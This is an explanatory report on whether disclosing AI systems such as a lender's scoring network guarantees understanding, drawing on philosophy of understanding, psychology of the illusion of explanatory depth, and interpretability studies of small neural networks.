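# Does transparency guarantee understanding? Explainability, interpretability, intelligibility and comprehensibility as replacements for transparency

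## What transparency means and what it was expected to do

In government, business and computing, transparency means disclosing true information about a system or institution to someone outside it. Campaigners, lawmakers and engineers have asked for it because they expected that people who can see how a decision is made can understand it and challenge it if it is wrong. This expectation is in doubt for computer programs that make or prepare decisions about people, because some of them are hard to understand even for someone who has all their code. Researchers and regulators have therefore proposed other ideals, such as explainability and interpretability, to replace or supplement transparency.

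Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because a scoring program gave her application a score below the lender's cutoff. If she asks why, the lender could give her the program's code and the numbers it computes with. It could give her a short rule, such as "we refuse anyone whose debt payments take more than 40 percent of income". It could list the factors that counted: debts relative to income, late payments, and the average age of her accounts. Or it could give a reason in plain language, such as "your existing debts are too high for your income". The code and numbers are the fullest disclosure, but probably the least useful to her.

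An algorithm is a finite series of steps that turns an input into an output, and a program is an algorithm written in code that a computer can run. In older scoring programs, people chose the steps. Many newer programs contain a neural network, a mathematical function built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it on. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's outputs with known answers (for the lender, which past borrowers repaid) and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the errors. The result is a long list of numbers that predicts repayment well but comes with no explanation of what the numbers mean.

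People call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell how one leads to the other. Mihály Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, points out that the name is odd, since anyone with access can examine every bit of a trained model. He argues that the model lacks understandability. The term "black box" can refer to a system whose workings are hidden, or to one whose workings are visible but make no sense to the person examining them.

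### The promise of transparency

The demand for openness is much older than computers. The public-finance scholar David Heald traces much of the modern idea to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called it "publicity" (*The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, 2022). Transparency spread as a policy tool in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when anti-corruption debates led to a push for more open governments and companies (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, 2023). It has since become one of the most common principles in ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI).

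Ida Koivisto, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, said in a 2021 interview that people want transparency because it makes power visible and therefore controllable (*Can transparency make automated decision-making understandable?*, Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence). With algorithms, the idea is to look inside the black box and fix whatever needs fixing. *Transparency in search of a theory*, by the legal scholar Mark Fenster, describes a similar ideal in political theory: the more visible a government is, the more democratic, accountable and legitimate it appears. Fenster adds that disclosure keeps disappointing, because there is never enough of it and it often seems to produce neither better policies nor a more accountable state. He concludes that the theory itself is wrong because it rests on far too simple a picture of communication.

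In the loan case, the promise is that the lender discloses how it scores applicants, and the applicant looks and so understands why it refused her. She then acts on this by correcting a mistake in her file, paying down a debt or complaining to a regulator. The step from looking to understanding is the doubtful one, and people tend to accept it without argument because it is already part of ordinary language. English speakers say "I see" when they mean "I understand". Heald notes how often writers on transparency use the image of glass, and Koivisto, whom Larsson and colleagues cite, calls the notion "ocularcentric", or centred on the eye.

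The image fits some cases well. A voter who watches through a glass wall as officials count ballots already knows what counting is, so a clear view is all she needs to notice a ballot going onto the wrong pile. An equally clear view of a model's ten million weights would not be enough for her to understand what the model is doing.

Such doubts brought new words into the debate. Koivisto lists explainability, interpretability, intelligibility, explicability, understandability and comprehensibility, and remarks that they all imply transparency is not enough. The concern is older than these words. Héder dates systematic work on making computers understandable to the 1980s, when the study of human-computer interaction took shape. In a 1986 book, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores tried to replace loose words like "user-friendly" with design principles drawn from cognitive science and phenomenology.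 AI programs of that period consisted of data structures and rules that people had designed, so their makers could see how they worked. Machine learning replaced the designed rules with machine-generated models, and makers could no longer see how their programs worked.

The new words then spread before researchers agreed on what they meant. By 2016, many papers declared their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and the computer scientist Lipton concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the term referred to several different ideas. Confusion persists even among careful authors. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) warn that researchers often use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but they later had to admit in a footnote that they had themselves applied a published definition of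 interpretability to the word "explainability". Koivisto is wary of replacing transparency with explanation at all, because she thinks it would value secondhand knowledge above firsthand knowledge.

### Thin and thick transparency

The word "transparency" has a thin sense, which is disclosure alone, and a thick sense, in which a thing counts as transparent only if people can understand it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) collects seven definitions from across the AI literature, and both senses appear among them. Four of the definitions require disclosure in a form that its audience can comprehend. Two, from work on reproducibility and on fairness, require only disclosure. The last, from work on interpretability, requires an explanation that aids understanding.

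Lipton offers the most careful account of the thick sense, in which transparency implies some understanding of how a model works. He distinguishes three kinds. A model has *simulatability* if a person with the input and the model's parameters can, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Suppose that the lender uses a simple scorecard instead of a neural network. Every applicant starts with 60 points. She loses one point for each percent of her income that goes on debt payments and five for each late payment, and gains two for each year of her accounts' average age. The lender accepts anyone with 25 points or more. Our applicant spends 45 percent of her income on debt payments, has paid late once, and has held her accounts for five years on average, so her score is 60 − 45 − 5 + 10 = 20. With the scorecard, she can check the refusal in a minute and work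 out that she would have got the loan if her debt payments had taken 40 percent of her income.

Real credit scoring has sometimes been close to this. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-score company, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors and turns the sum into a probability. But a simple type of model can still fail the test of simulatability, as a scorecard with four thousand lines would. Lipton argues that very large linear models, unwieldy lists of rules and deep decision trees could all be less transparent than a compact neural network.

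*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The scorecard is decomposable, since a rule like "five points off for each late payment" is easy to understand. A four-thousand-line card might be decomposable too, even though nobody could keep all of it in mind. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on decomposability, because the meaning of a single weight depends on what else is in the model. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, a lender's model might penalise applicants for having many accounts, but stop doing so once it also includes their age.

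Lipton's last kind of transparency, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks (networks with many layers). The guarantee matters more to a lender that retrains its model every month on new borrowers than to an applicant, who would rarely ask for one.

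All three kinds describe how well a person can understand a system, regardless of who has access to it. A scorecard can be simulatable even if it is kept secret, and publishing a large network's weights does not make the network simulatable.

In the thick sense, transparency therefore guarantees understanding by definition, because nobody would call a system transparent if it weren't understood. In the thin sense, the question is open. It matters in practice because a legislature can order a lender to publish its code but cannot order applicants to understand it. Someone who argues for publication and then assumes that applicants will understand their refusals has switched from the thin sense to the thick one. To avoid this, from here on this report uses "transparency" without a qualifier to mean disclosure.

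Heald makes a related distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is *nominal* when there is apparent compliance with laws and standards but obstacles to understanding keep the information from reaching its audience. *Effective* transparency requires an audience that can get the information, understand it and use it. In Heald's stylised graph, the two rise together at first, then nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency peaks and falls. He calls the gap a "transparency illusion". The graph shows a possibility and contains no measurements, but Heald gives the United Kingdom as an example. The country scores highly in international rankings of fiscal openness, yet for more than 25 years its Treasury denied that it used public-private partnerships to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In May 2018 John Manzoni, the chief executive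 of the civil service, told a parliamentary committee that this was the key motivation, although the official position remained the opposite.

Heald also observes that the volume of disclosed material can overwhelm its intended user, and that an executive might deliberately flood people with documents to make a transparency law ineffective. A lender that sent the applicant several gigabytes of model weights would disclose more than one that sent her a single sentence, but might well leave her worse informed.

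A survey suggests that existing disclosures suit some audiences better than others. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, questioned 400 people about generative AI. Among people who build these systems, 53 percent said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28 percent of ordinary users. The survey measured satisfaction rather than comprehension, so it does not show that the builders understood more. The result still fits Heald's point that the effect of a disclosure depends on who receives it.

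### What disclosure can leave opaque

The opposite of transparency in the thick sense is opacity, which philosophers have defined more exactly. Much of their discussion starts from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). It calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if she does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that matter for justifying the result). The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no one can examine and justify every step of the computation.

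The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. The same scoring program can be opaque to the applicant and much less so to the engineer who maintains it, and a disclosure can make it less opaque to one of them but not the other. The definition also leaves open what it takes to "know" an element. Once the applicant has the file of weights, she can look up any number in it, but she may still not understand how the program scores her. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of computer tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise in it the properties that interest us, such as turbulence or temperature. For the applicant, the equivalent of temperature would be a statement like "recent debts count for more than old ones". No line of the file contains that statement,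 even if it is true of the network. It is therefore better to count a process as opaque to anyone who does not know its relevant elements or cannot grasp them.

Humans and natural processes can also be opaque in this sense. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) argues that people recognised such opacity in natural, psychological and social processes long before computers. Its example is the brain, where much of what happens is inaccessible to the brain's owner, who can follow only the inputs and outputs. Lipton also remarks that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency. If a loan officer had refused the applicant after an interview, nobody could have stepped through the officer's reasoning calculation by calculation. So opacity alone does not make the scoring program worse than the person it replaced.

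How much disclosure helps depends on the source of the opacity. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure removes secrecy if it is true and complete. If the lender had been hiding its program as a trade secret, publishing it would end the secrecy.

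Publishing code does not directly address technical illiteracy, because an applicant who cannot read the code gains nothing from it by itself. She could take a course or, more plausibly, find someone to read it for her, such as a consumer group or a journalist. Disclosure would then benefit her even if she never understood the program herself, though she would be relying on their word.

The opacity that comes from machine learning itself remains after publication, even for experts. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale of human reasoning. A network trained to predict repayment may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that match no concept a banker uses. The applicant's hired expert can confirm that the published program gives her a failing score and still have no good explanation for it.

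The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what skilled people with full access may still not know. She uses "transparency" to mean knowledge of a system and separates three forms of it. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used. Creel's main claim is that a person can have any one of these without the others.

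Each corresponds to something the applicant might want to know. With functional transparency, she would know what rule the lender's network in effect follows. She could get some of this knowledge from a short, accurate rule without seeing any code. Neither she nor her expert would get it from the code and weights. Creel explains why with the example of a network that classifies images. We know the learning algorithm but not the "algorithm" that the network has learned. If the network is small enough, an observer could trace every neuron's response to a new image and so predict the classification. Without further analysis, the observer still would not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed.

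Creel uses the same point against Humphreys, who had suggested in earlier work that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could examine each step. She replies that any program can be traced this way in principle, but tracing a long one could take more than a lifetime. Even a finished trace might not show how the steps work together. She has a related objection to Lipton's simulatability, at least on one reading. A single path from input to output may be easy to follow only because it is short. If the program had stopped at once with an error message because a required field was blank, the applicant could trace that result completely and learn nothing about how the lender scores anyone.

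Structural transparency matters most for finding mistakes in the code. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors unknown to the cosmologists who had been using the packages for their research. A lender's program could contain a similar unnoticed error, such as a function that treats a missing income figure as zero. Publishing the code gives outsiders a chance to find it, and the cosmologists' experience suggests that even expert users can miss such errors for a long time.

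Run transparency may be the most useful of the three to someone who has been refused. The credit file the program received that day may have listed a debt she had already repaid. The code and the weights could both be correct, so inspecting them would not reveal the error, but a list of the factors and the values the program used for her would. Creel gives a more serious example of a problem in the data. Some American courts use risk scores to predict who will reoffend, and these scores often draw on the number of prior arrests. Where the chance of arrest for the same offence differs by race, the arrest record introduces a racial bias that nobody could find by reading the algorithm or the code without knowing how the data were produced.

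Another kind of opacity arises during training, before the network scores anyone. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish *prediction opacity*, ignorance of the real-world patterns that a trained network encodes, from *learning opacity*, a lack of understanding of how its weights develop during training. Learning opacity does not come from limited access. Researchers can have the source code, the training data, the learning algorithm and all its settings, which together describe the training process completely and exactly, and still be unable to predict even roughly what it will do.

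Stein and Raidl trace this to three features that neural networks share with complex systems in nature, such as the weather or animal populations. One is sensitivity to the starting weights. Researchers draw these weights at random from a probability distribution, and changing a single parameter of the distribution can determine whether training succeeds. In one set of experiments they cite, the choice of distribution changed test error by up to 12 percent.

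Another feature is feedback, which is visible in the rule for adjusting a weight:

new weight = old weight − ε × slope

Here the slope measures how quickly the network's error grows as this one weight increases, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. The slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, so each adjustment affects later adjustments throughout the network, and researchers struggle to find a tractable theory of the whole process. Instead, they run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference.

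The remaining feature is sensitivity to the training data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to detect. After training on the altered set, the network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

Since learning depends on all three features, Stein and Raidl suspect that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible. But their standard of understanding is demanding. They mostly ask whether a researcher can foresee the general character of a training run without carrying it out, and people who cannot do this may still learn a good deal about a network once it exists. The applicant's questions are mostly about the finished network, where the obstacle is prediction opacity. Learning opacity would matter to her if she asked why the network came to count a late payment so heavily, since the engineers who trained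 it might not know. It matters more to the lender, which has to decide whether a network retrained on this year's borrowers will treat applicants like her as the old one did.

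## What understanding requires beyond information

Stein and Raidl argue that researchers can have complete information about a training run and still fail to understand it. To describe what is missing, philosophers distinguish three states that people often conflate in ordinary speech. The loan applicant knows *that* the lender refused her as soon as she opens its letter. She knows *why* if the letter gives a true reason, such as that her debts are too high for her income, and she has good grounds to believe it. She may still not *understand* why. She could repeat the reason without any idea of how much debt is too much, or whether a better payment record would have made up for it.

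The best-known case for separating knowing why from understanding why comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2009). In *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, he imagines that faulty wiring has burnt his house down. His young son asks why the house burnt down, and Pritchard tells him, but the boy has no idea how faulty wiring might cause a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy now knows why the house burnt down but does not understand why.

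### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a detailed account of what the boy lacks. In *Understanding Why* (2016) she considers someone who understands why *p* is the case, where *q* is the reason, and lists six things that this person can do in the right circumstances. Suppose that the lender uses the simple scorecard described earlier, on which the applicant scored 20 points and needed 25. Here *p* is her refusal, and *q* is that her debt payments take 45 percent of her income when someone with her record can afford only 40. If she understands why the lender refused her, she can do the following:

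1. Follow someone else's explanation of *p*. When a clerk takes her through the subtraction, she sees why she ended up five points short.
2. Explain *p* in her own words. She can tell her sister that her debts use up more points than she can spare.
3. Conclude *p* from *q*. If she had seen only her own figures, she would have expected a refusal.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. Her sister has the same record but spends 38 percent of her income on debts, so she works out that her sister would pass with 27 points.
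5. Supply *q* when told *p*. Asked why the lender turned her down, she names her debts and not her job or her address.
6. Supply the reason for a similar outcome. A neighbour spends only 20 percent of his income on debts but has paid late five times and has held his accounts for two years. He scores 19, and she can tell that the late payments were to blame.

The single sentence in the lender's letter would let her do the fifth task and little else. She could not do the fourth or the sixth, because the sentence gives no limit for debts and does not mention late payments.

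Hills says that *grasping* the relationship between *p* and *q* underlies these abilities. A person who grasps it has the relationship under her control and can manipulate it in thought, as the applicant does when she changes a figure and follows the effect on the score. She therefore grasps a dependence, that is, how the outcome varies with what produces it.

Understanding comes in degrees. Ross (2018), in *Is understanding reducible?*, compares two people who both know that faulty wiring burnt a house down. One learned this from a reliable informant, and the other is an experienced electrician who worked it out by inspecting the scene. The electrician understands the fire better. How much understanding is enough depends on the setting. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, notes that a child who says the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it may count as understanding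 the orbit by classroom standards, but not by those of a university seminar.

Wei builds a formal logic with levels of understanding, from minimal through everyday and scientific to an ideal that nobody reaches in practice. The minimal level requires only an explanation, and the everyday level roughly also requires a grasp of why that explanation explains. The logic also ranks an either-or explanation below each of the explanations it combines, because it leaves open which of them is right. By that standard, a letter saying the lender refused the applicant for "high debts, late payments or a short credit history" gives her less understanding than one that cites only her high debts.

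Understanding one refusal also differs from understanding the whole scoring system. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separates understanding why a model made a decision from *objectual* understanding, which is a grasp of the model itself. He treats them as different levels of the same thing, and argues that people need some simplified picture of an opaque model before they can understand any of its decisions. Hills's list supports him, since two of her six abilities concern cases other than the one at hand. But the applicant needs to grasp only how the lender scores people roughly like her, while a regulator checking whether the lender treats older applicants fairly would need to grasp much more.

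### Whether understanding is only more knowledge

In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), the philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends the view that understanding is nothing more than knowledge, so a person understands why something happened if and only if she knows why it happened. If so, a lender could in principle give an applicant understanding by telling her enough.

Pritchard's case looks like a counterexample because father and son seem to know the same thing about the cause of the fire, yet only the father understands it, so something other than knowledge must make the difference. Sliwa replies that they do not know the same thing, because the father learns much more from hearing "faulty wiring". He already knew that frayed cables can spark, that a heater can set light to curtains and that some owners burn their houses down for the insurance money, so he can now rule out the heater, the fraud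 and a careless smoker. The boy can perhaps rule out only that somebody started the fire on purpose.

On this account, the boy understands a little, just as he knows a little. Sliwa holds that if he has no idea what wiring is, he doesn't even know why the house burnt down. He knows only that a certain sentence, whatever it means, is true. An applicant whose letter gives a "thin file" as the reason is in the same position if she doesn't know that the phrase means a short credit history.

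Hills and Pritchard also think that someone who is lucky to have found the truth can understand without knowing. In Pritchard's example, a homeowner is told the cause of a fire by a real fire officer but could easily have asked an impostor. He holds that the homeowner understands the cause but, because of this luck, does not know it. Sliwa objects that "she understands why the drug works but does not know why it works" sounds like a contradiction. She adds that this kind of luck is common and usually does not prevent knowledge. For example, a detective who notices the decisive clue only because a spider walked over it still knows who committed the murder.

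Sliwa later refined her view to say that understanding requires a *sufficient amount* of knowledge, where the amount depends on the context and is measured by the possibilities a person can recognise and rule out. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira argues against both this formula and the evidence from language. The odd sentences may sound contradictory only because speakers assume that knowing and understanding go together, as they usually do. Palmira's main objection is that the formula leads to an infinite regress. To rule out the possibilities that matter in a context, a person must know enough about the context to tell which ones matter. By the same formula, that requires ruling out the possibilities that matter in some further context, and so on.

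The regress starts only if picking out what matters always takes this demanding kind of knowledge, and Sliwa could answer that people often do it through training or habit. Palmira's objection still describes a real difficulty for anyone facing a long disclosure. An applicant who receives three hundred pages about a scoring system has to work out for herself which of them bear on her refusal.

The abilities Hills lists do not settle the dispute. Many philosophers have concluded from such lists that understanding is a kind of know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle, that no number of facts can provide. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions require the same cognitive abilities as ordinary factual knowledge. If Sullivan is right, Sliwa can accept every ability on Hills's list.

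Even so, Sliwa's view supports disclosure less than it first seems to. Ross points out that knowledge must be well connected before it amounts to understanding, because someone may know a great deal and be unable to draw on it all at once. He also doubts that experts strictly know everything that contributes to their understanding. And on Sliwa's own account, what people learn from a statement depends on what they knew before. The published weights of a network determine how it would score any applicant, but a reader who cannot tell which possibilities they rule out gains almost none of the knowledge Sliwa has in mind. To provide understanding in this way, a lender would have to start from what each applicant already knows. Sliwa does accept that people can gain understanding by taking someone's word, which bears on Koivisto's worry about secondhand knowledge.

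### Whether understanding must be strictly true

Since nobody can know something false, Sliwa's view implies that understanding consists of truths. The philosopher Catherine Elgin disagrees. In *True Enough* (2017) she points out that scientists openly use models and idealisations they know to be untrue, and expect to replace them with better models, never with the plain truth. She calls these devices "felicitous falsehoods" and considers them central to scientific understanding. A reviewer of the book gives the example of astronomers, who may treat planets as points with mass but no size when calculating orbits.

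Much of the debate concerns the ideal gas law, which Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, describe as its front line:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The usual derivation assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. Yet someone who knows the law can see at once that heating a sealed tank raises the pressure in proportion to the temperature. A list of every molecule's position and speed would not make this apparent.

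Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, uses such cases to argue that scientists not only may leave details out but should, because too much information hides the patterns that understanding depends on. Elsewhere she remarks that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand fluids or animal populations (Elgin, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*). If Elgin is right, more true information can reduce understanding even for a reader with unlimited patience.

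This view risks counting too much as understanding. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was also false and also made useful predictions. Elgin therefore requires an account to stay connected to the facts, a connection she calls its "tether" in *True Enough*. More moderate philosophers allow peripheral falsehoods but insist that an account's central claims be true. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, accept that idealisations often advance science, but think that Elgin and others greatly overstate their importance for understanding.

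The lender's short rule, "We refuse anyone whose debt payments take more than 40 percent of income," is not true of every applicant. Someone with no late payments and ten-year-old accounts would pass at 50 percent, with 30 points. But the rule is exactly right for anyone with one late payment and five-year-old accounts, like our applicant. She can use it to plan her next application as long as her other figures stay the same. If she cut her debt payments to 39 percent and then paid another bill late, she would pass under the rule, but the scorecard would give her only 21 points.

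A philosopher who holds that understanding requires truth can say that the loan applicant understands her refusal because the false general rule contains a true one about people with her record. Elgin can say that the simple rule itself gave her that understanding. On both views, she also needs to know where the rule stops working, so a lender's explanation that omits those limits is incomplete. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) extends Elgin's argument to simplified explanations of AI models, whose limits are much harder to find.

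### The feeling of understanding

People often judge whether they understand something by how it feels, but the feeling is a poor guide, as the philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He traces it largely to two well-documented psychological biases. Hindsight bias leads people to think they could have predicted an outcome they have only just learned, and overconfidence leads them to rate their judgements as more accurate than they are. Both can make an explanation feel right whether or not it is. Once the applicant has read that her debts are too high, the refusal may seem obvious, but it might have seemed just as obvious if the letter had blamed the age of her accounts. Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, accepts that the feeling is unreliable but argues that scientists still need intelligible theories, meaning ones they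 can work with.

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), a series of twelve studies, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far the feeling of understanding can mislead. In the first study, 16 Yale graduate students were trained on a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, mostly devices. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the devices work, such as the zipper, the flush toilet or the cylinder lock, and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a test question about each device, and re-rated their original understanding after reading an expert's description. Their ratings fell when they tried to explain. A second study with 33 Yale undergraduates found the same drop, which Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth.

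Later studies in the series suggest that the students had not simply become more modest, as they might after any test. Ratings fell for natural phenomena such as tides, but hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking cookies. People seem to be especially bad at judging whether they know how something works. Rozenblit and Keil also found that overconfidence was greatest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. They suggest that people who can work out a mechanism while looking at it mistake this for being able to explain it from memory. This is a problem for the idea of transparency as glass, because seeing the parts clearly may increase people's feeling of understanding more than their actual understanding.

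Other researchers have found the illusion repeatedly. Candice Mills and Keil (2004) observed it in second and fourth graders, again for devices but not for procedures. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain how political policies would work, and their ratings of their own understanding fell, as they had for zippers. The team also reported that participants' views became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications and found the drop in rated understanding but not the moderation.

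These experiments mostly compare one self-rating with another, so by themselves they do not show how much anyone understood. Rebecca Lawson tested knowledge more directly in *The science of cycology* (2006) by asking people to complete a sketch of a bicycle and to pick out correct drawings. They often made serious mistakes, such as putting the chain around both wheels, even though most of them had seen bicycles all their lives, with every part in plain view.

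### Four tests of understanding

The feeling of understanding is unreliable, so anyone checking whether a disclosure or explanation has worked should look at what people can do afterwards. Four tests cover most of Hills's list and add action to it.

One test of understanding is to give the applicant the figures of someone she has not seen before and ask her to predict whether the lender would accept him. The test needs several new cases so that she is unlikely to pass by guessing or from memory. Even then, a clerk who has watched thousands of decisions might predict well from habit without knowing what produces them.

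She can name a difference that would have turned her refusal into an acceptance, such as debt payments of 40 percent instead of 45. This is harder for the clerk, who may notice that refused applicants tend to rent and wrongly conclude that buying a home would help.

*Intervene.* She makes a change and gets the result she intended. She has to choose something within her power and foresee its side effects. Otherwise, she might close her oldest account to pay off a debt and lose more points for the age of her accounts than she gains from the repayment. Failure here is weaker evidence that she doesn't understand, since she may understand the scorecard perfectly but lack the money to act on it.

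She can *explain the decision in her own words*, telling someone else why the lender refused her without repeating the letter. This ability is the easiest to fake, because someone can paraphrase the letter fluently while understanding it no better than the boy understood the wiring. The listener can check by asking about a case the letter did not cover, such as whether she would have been refused with the same debts but no late payments. She would not, because she would have had 25 points, exactly enough to pass.

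## The argument that disclosure alone does not bring understanding

A lender that publishes its scoring program cannot make its applicants able to predict a decision, name a difference that would have changed it, or explain it to someone else. The general argument behind this observation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disclosing a system gives people access to true information about it.
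2. Understanding a system requires a grasp of what depends on what in it.
3. Someone can have access to all the information about a system and still lack that grasp.
4. Therefore, disclosing a system does not guarantee that the people who examine it will understand it.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Most philosophers in this debate accept premise 2. Even Sliwa, who thinks understanding is only knowledge, can accept it as a description of what the person who understands knows. Anyone who rejects it has to say that the applicant understands her refusal even though she has no idea whether lower debts would have changed it. So the argument depends on premise 3.

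The conclusion is only that disclosure does not guarantee understanding, and one real case is enough to prove it. Disclosure could still help most people most of the time, and the argument includes no estimate of how often it fails.

Premise 3 can be true in two ways. Readers may have to work out the dependence from the information themselves, like the applicant when she opens a file of weights. Or they may be told the dependence outright and still be unable to use it, like Pritchard's son when he hears about the faulty wiring.

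### Networks with every weight in view

A neural network with published weights is about as open as a machine can be. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that networks are software, specified entirely in mathematics and code. People who study them don't have to worry, as physicists do, about the gap between a material object and their model of it. Their main obstacle is that the networks are hard to understand.

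Some networks are much easier to understand than others. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied small networks that play simple computer games. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, had written one of these networks by choosing every weight, without any training. The network plays Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero.

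The researchers gave these weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with the rules and source code of the game, and asked each model to translate the network into ordinary Python code. The models could analyse the numbers but could not run the network. Both finished in about six minutes or less, and both programs gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. In the network, two units track the ball's direction, four compute the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Anyone who knows this can predict the next move and knows that rearranging the bricks would not change it.

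Trained networks look very different, because training gives nearly every weight a nonzero value, usually a small one. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not part of the original experiments, and asked Astra to work out from the weights what each network did. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but missed most of the mechanics. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to whack the mole with an action that means "do nothing" in other games. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the falling, the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row, but did not identify the ship as the source of the hazards.

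The layout is easy to recover because each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the board. People can also see the layout by plotting the size of those weights as a heatmap. The mechanics are harder to recover because they depend on how the layers work together. Astra had every number and drew many true conclusions from them, but still could not work out what one of the player's few actions was for.

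The comparison between written and trained networks is imperfect because the models that translated the written network could use Python to analyse it, while Astra had to read the trained networks without tools. The readers were also AI models, so their failures are only indirect evidence about people. But the networks shared the same basic design and were equally open. If openness mattered most, a reader who got one of them completely right might have been expected to do better on the others.

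### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers have sometimes used a trained network's weights to explain fully what it does. In the best-known example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two, except that the count started again at 113 instead of twelve. The network was trained on 30 percent of the possible sums and soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right too.

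The network has more than 200,000 weights, and none of them looks like a rule for addition. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights together turn numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines two angles *x* and *y* with identities that many people learn at school:

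cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 270° and 150°, the cosine comes to 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine to (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. To choose its answer, the network then gives every hour on the clock a score. If *c* is the angle of the hour in question, the score is

cos(*x* + *y* − *c*) = cos(*x* + *y*) cos *c* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *c*

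Two o'clock gets the highest possible score, 1. Three o'clock gets 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side of the dial, gets −1.

On a dial with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about three degrees apart and would score almost the same. The network therefore uses five dials, whose hands go round 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as the hours run from 0 to 112, and adds up the scores from all five. Only the right answer gets the top score on every dial. To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved performance slightly.

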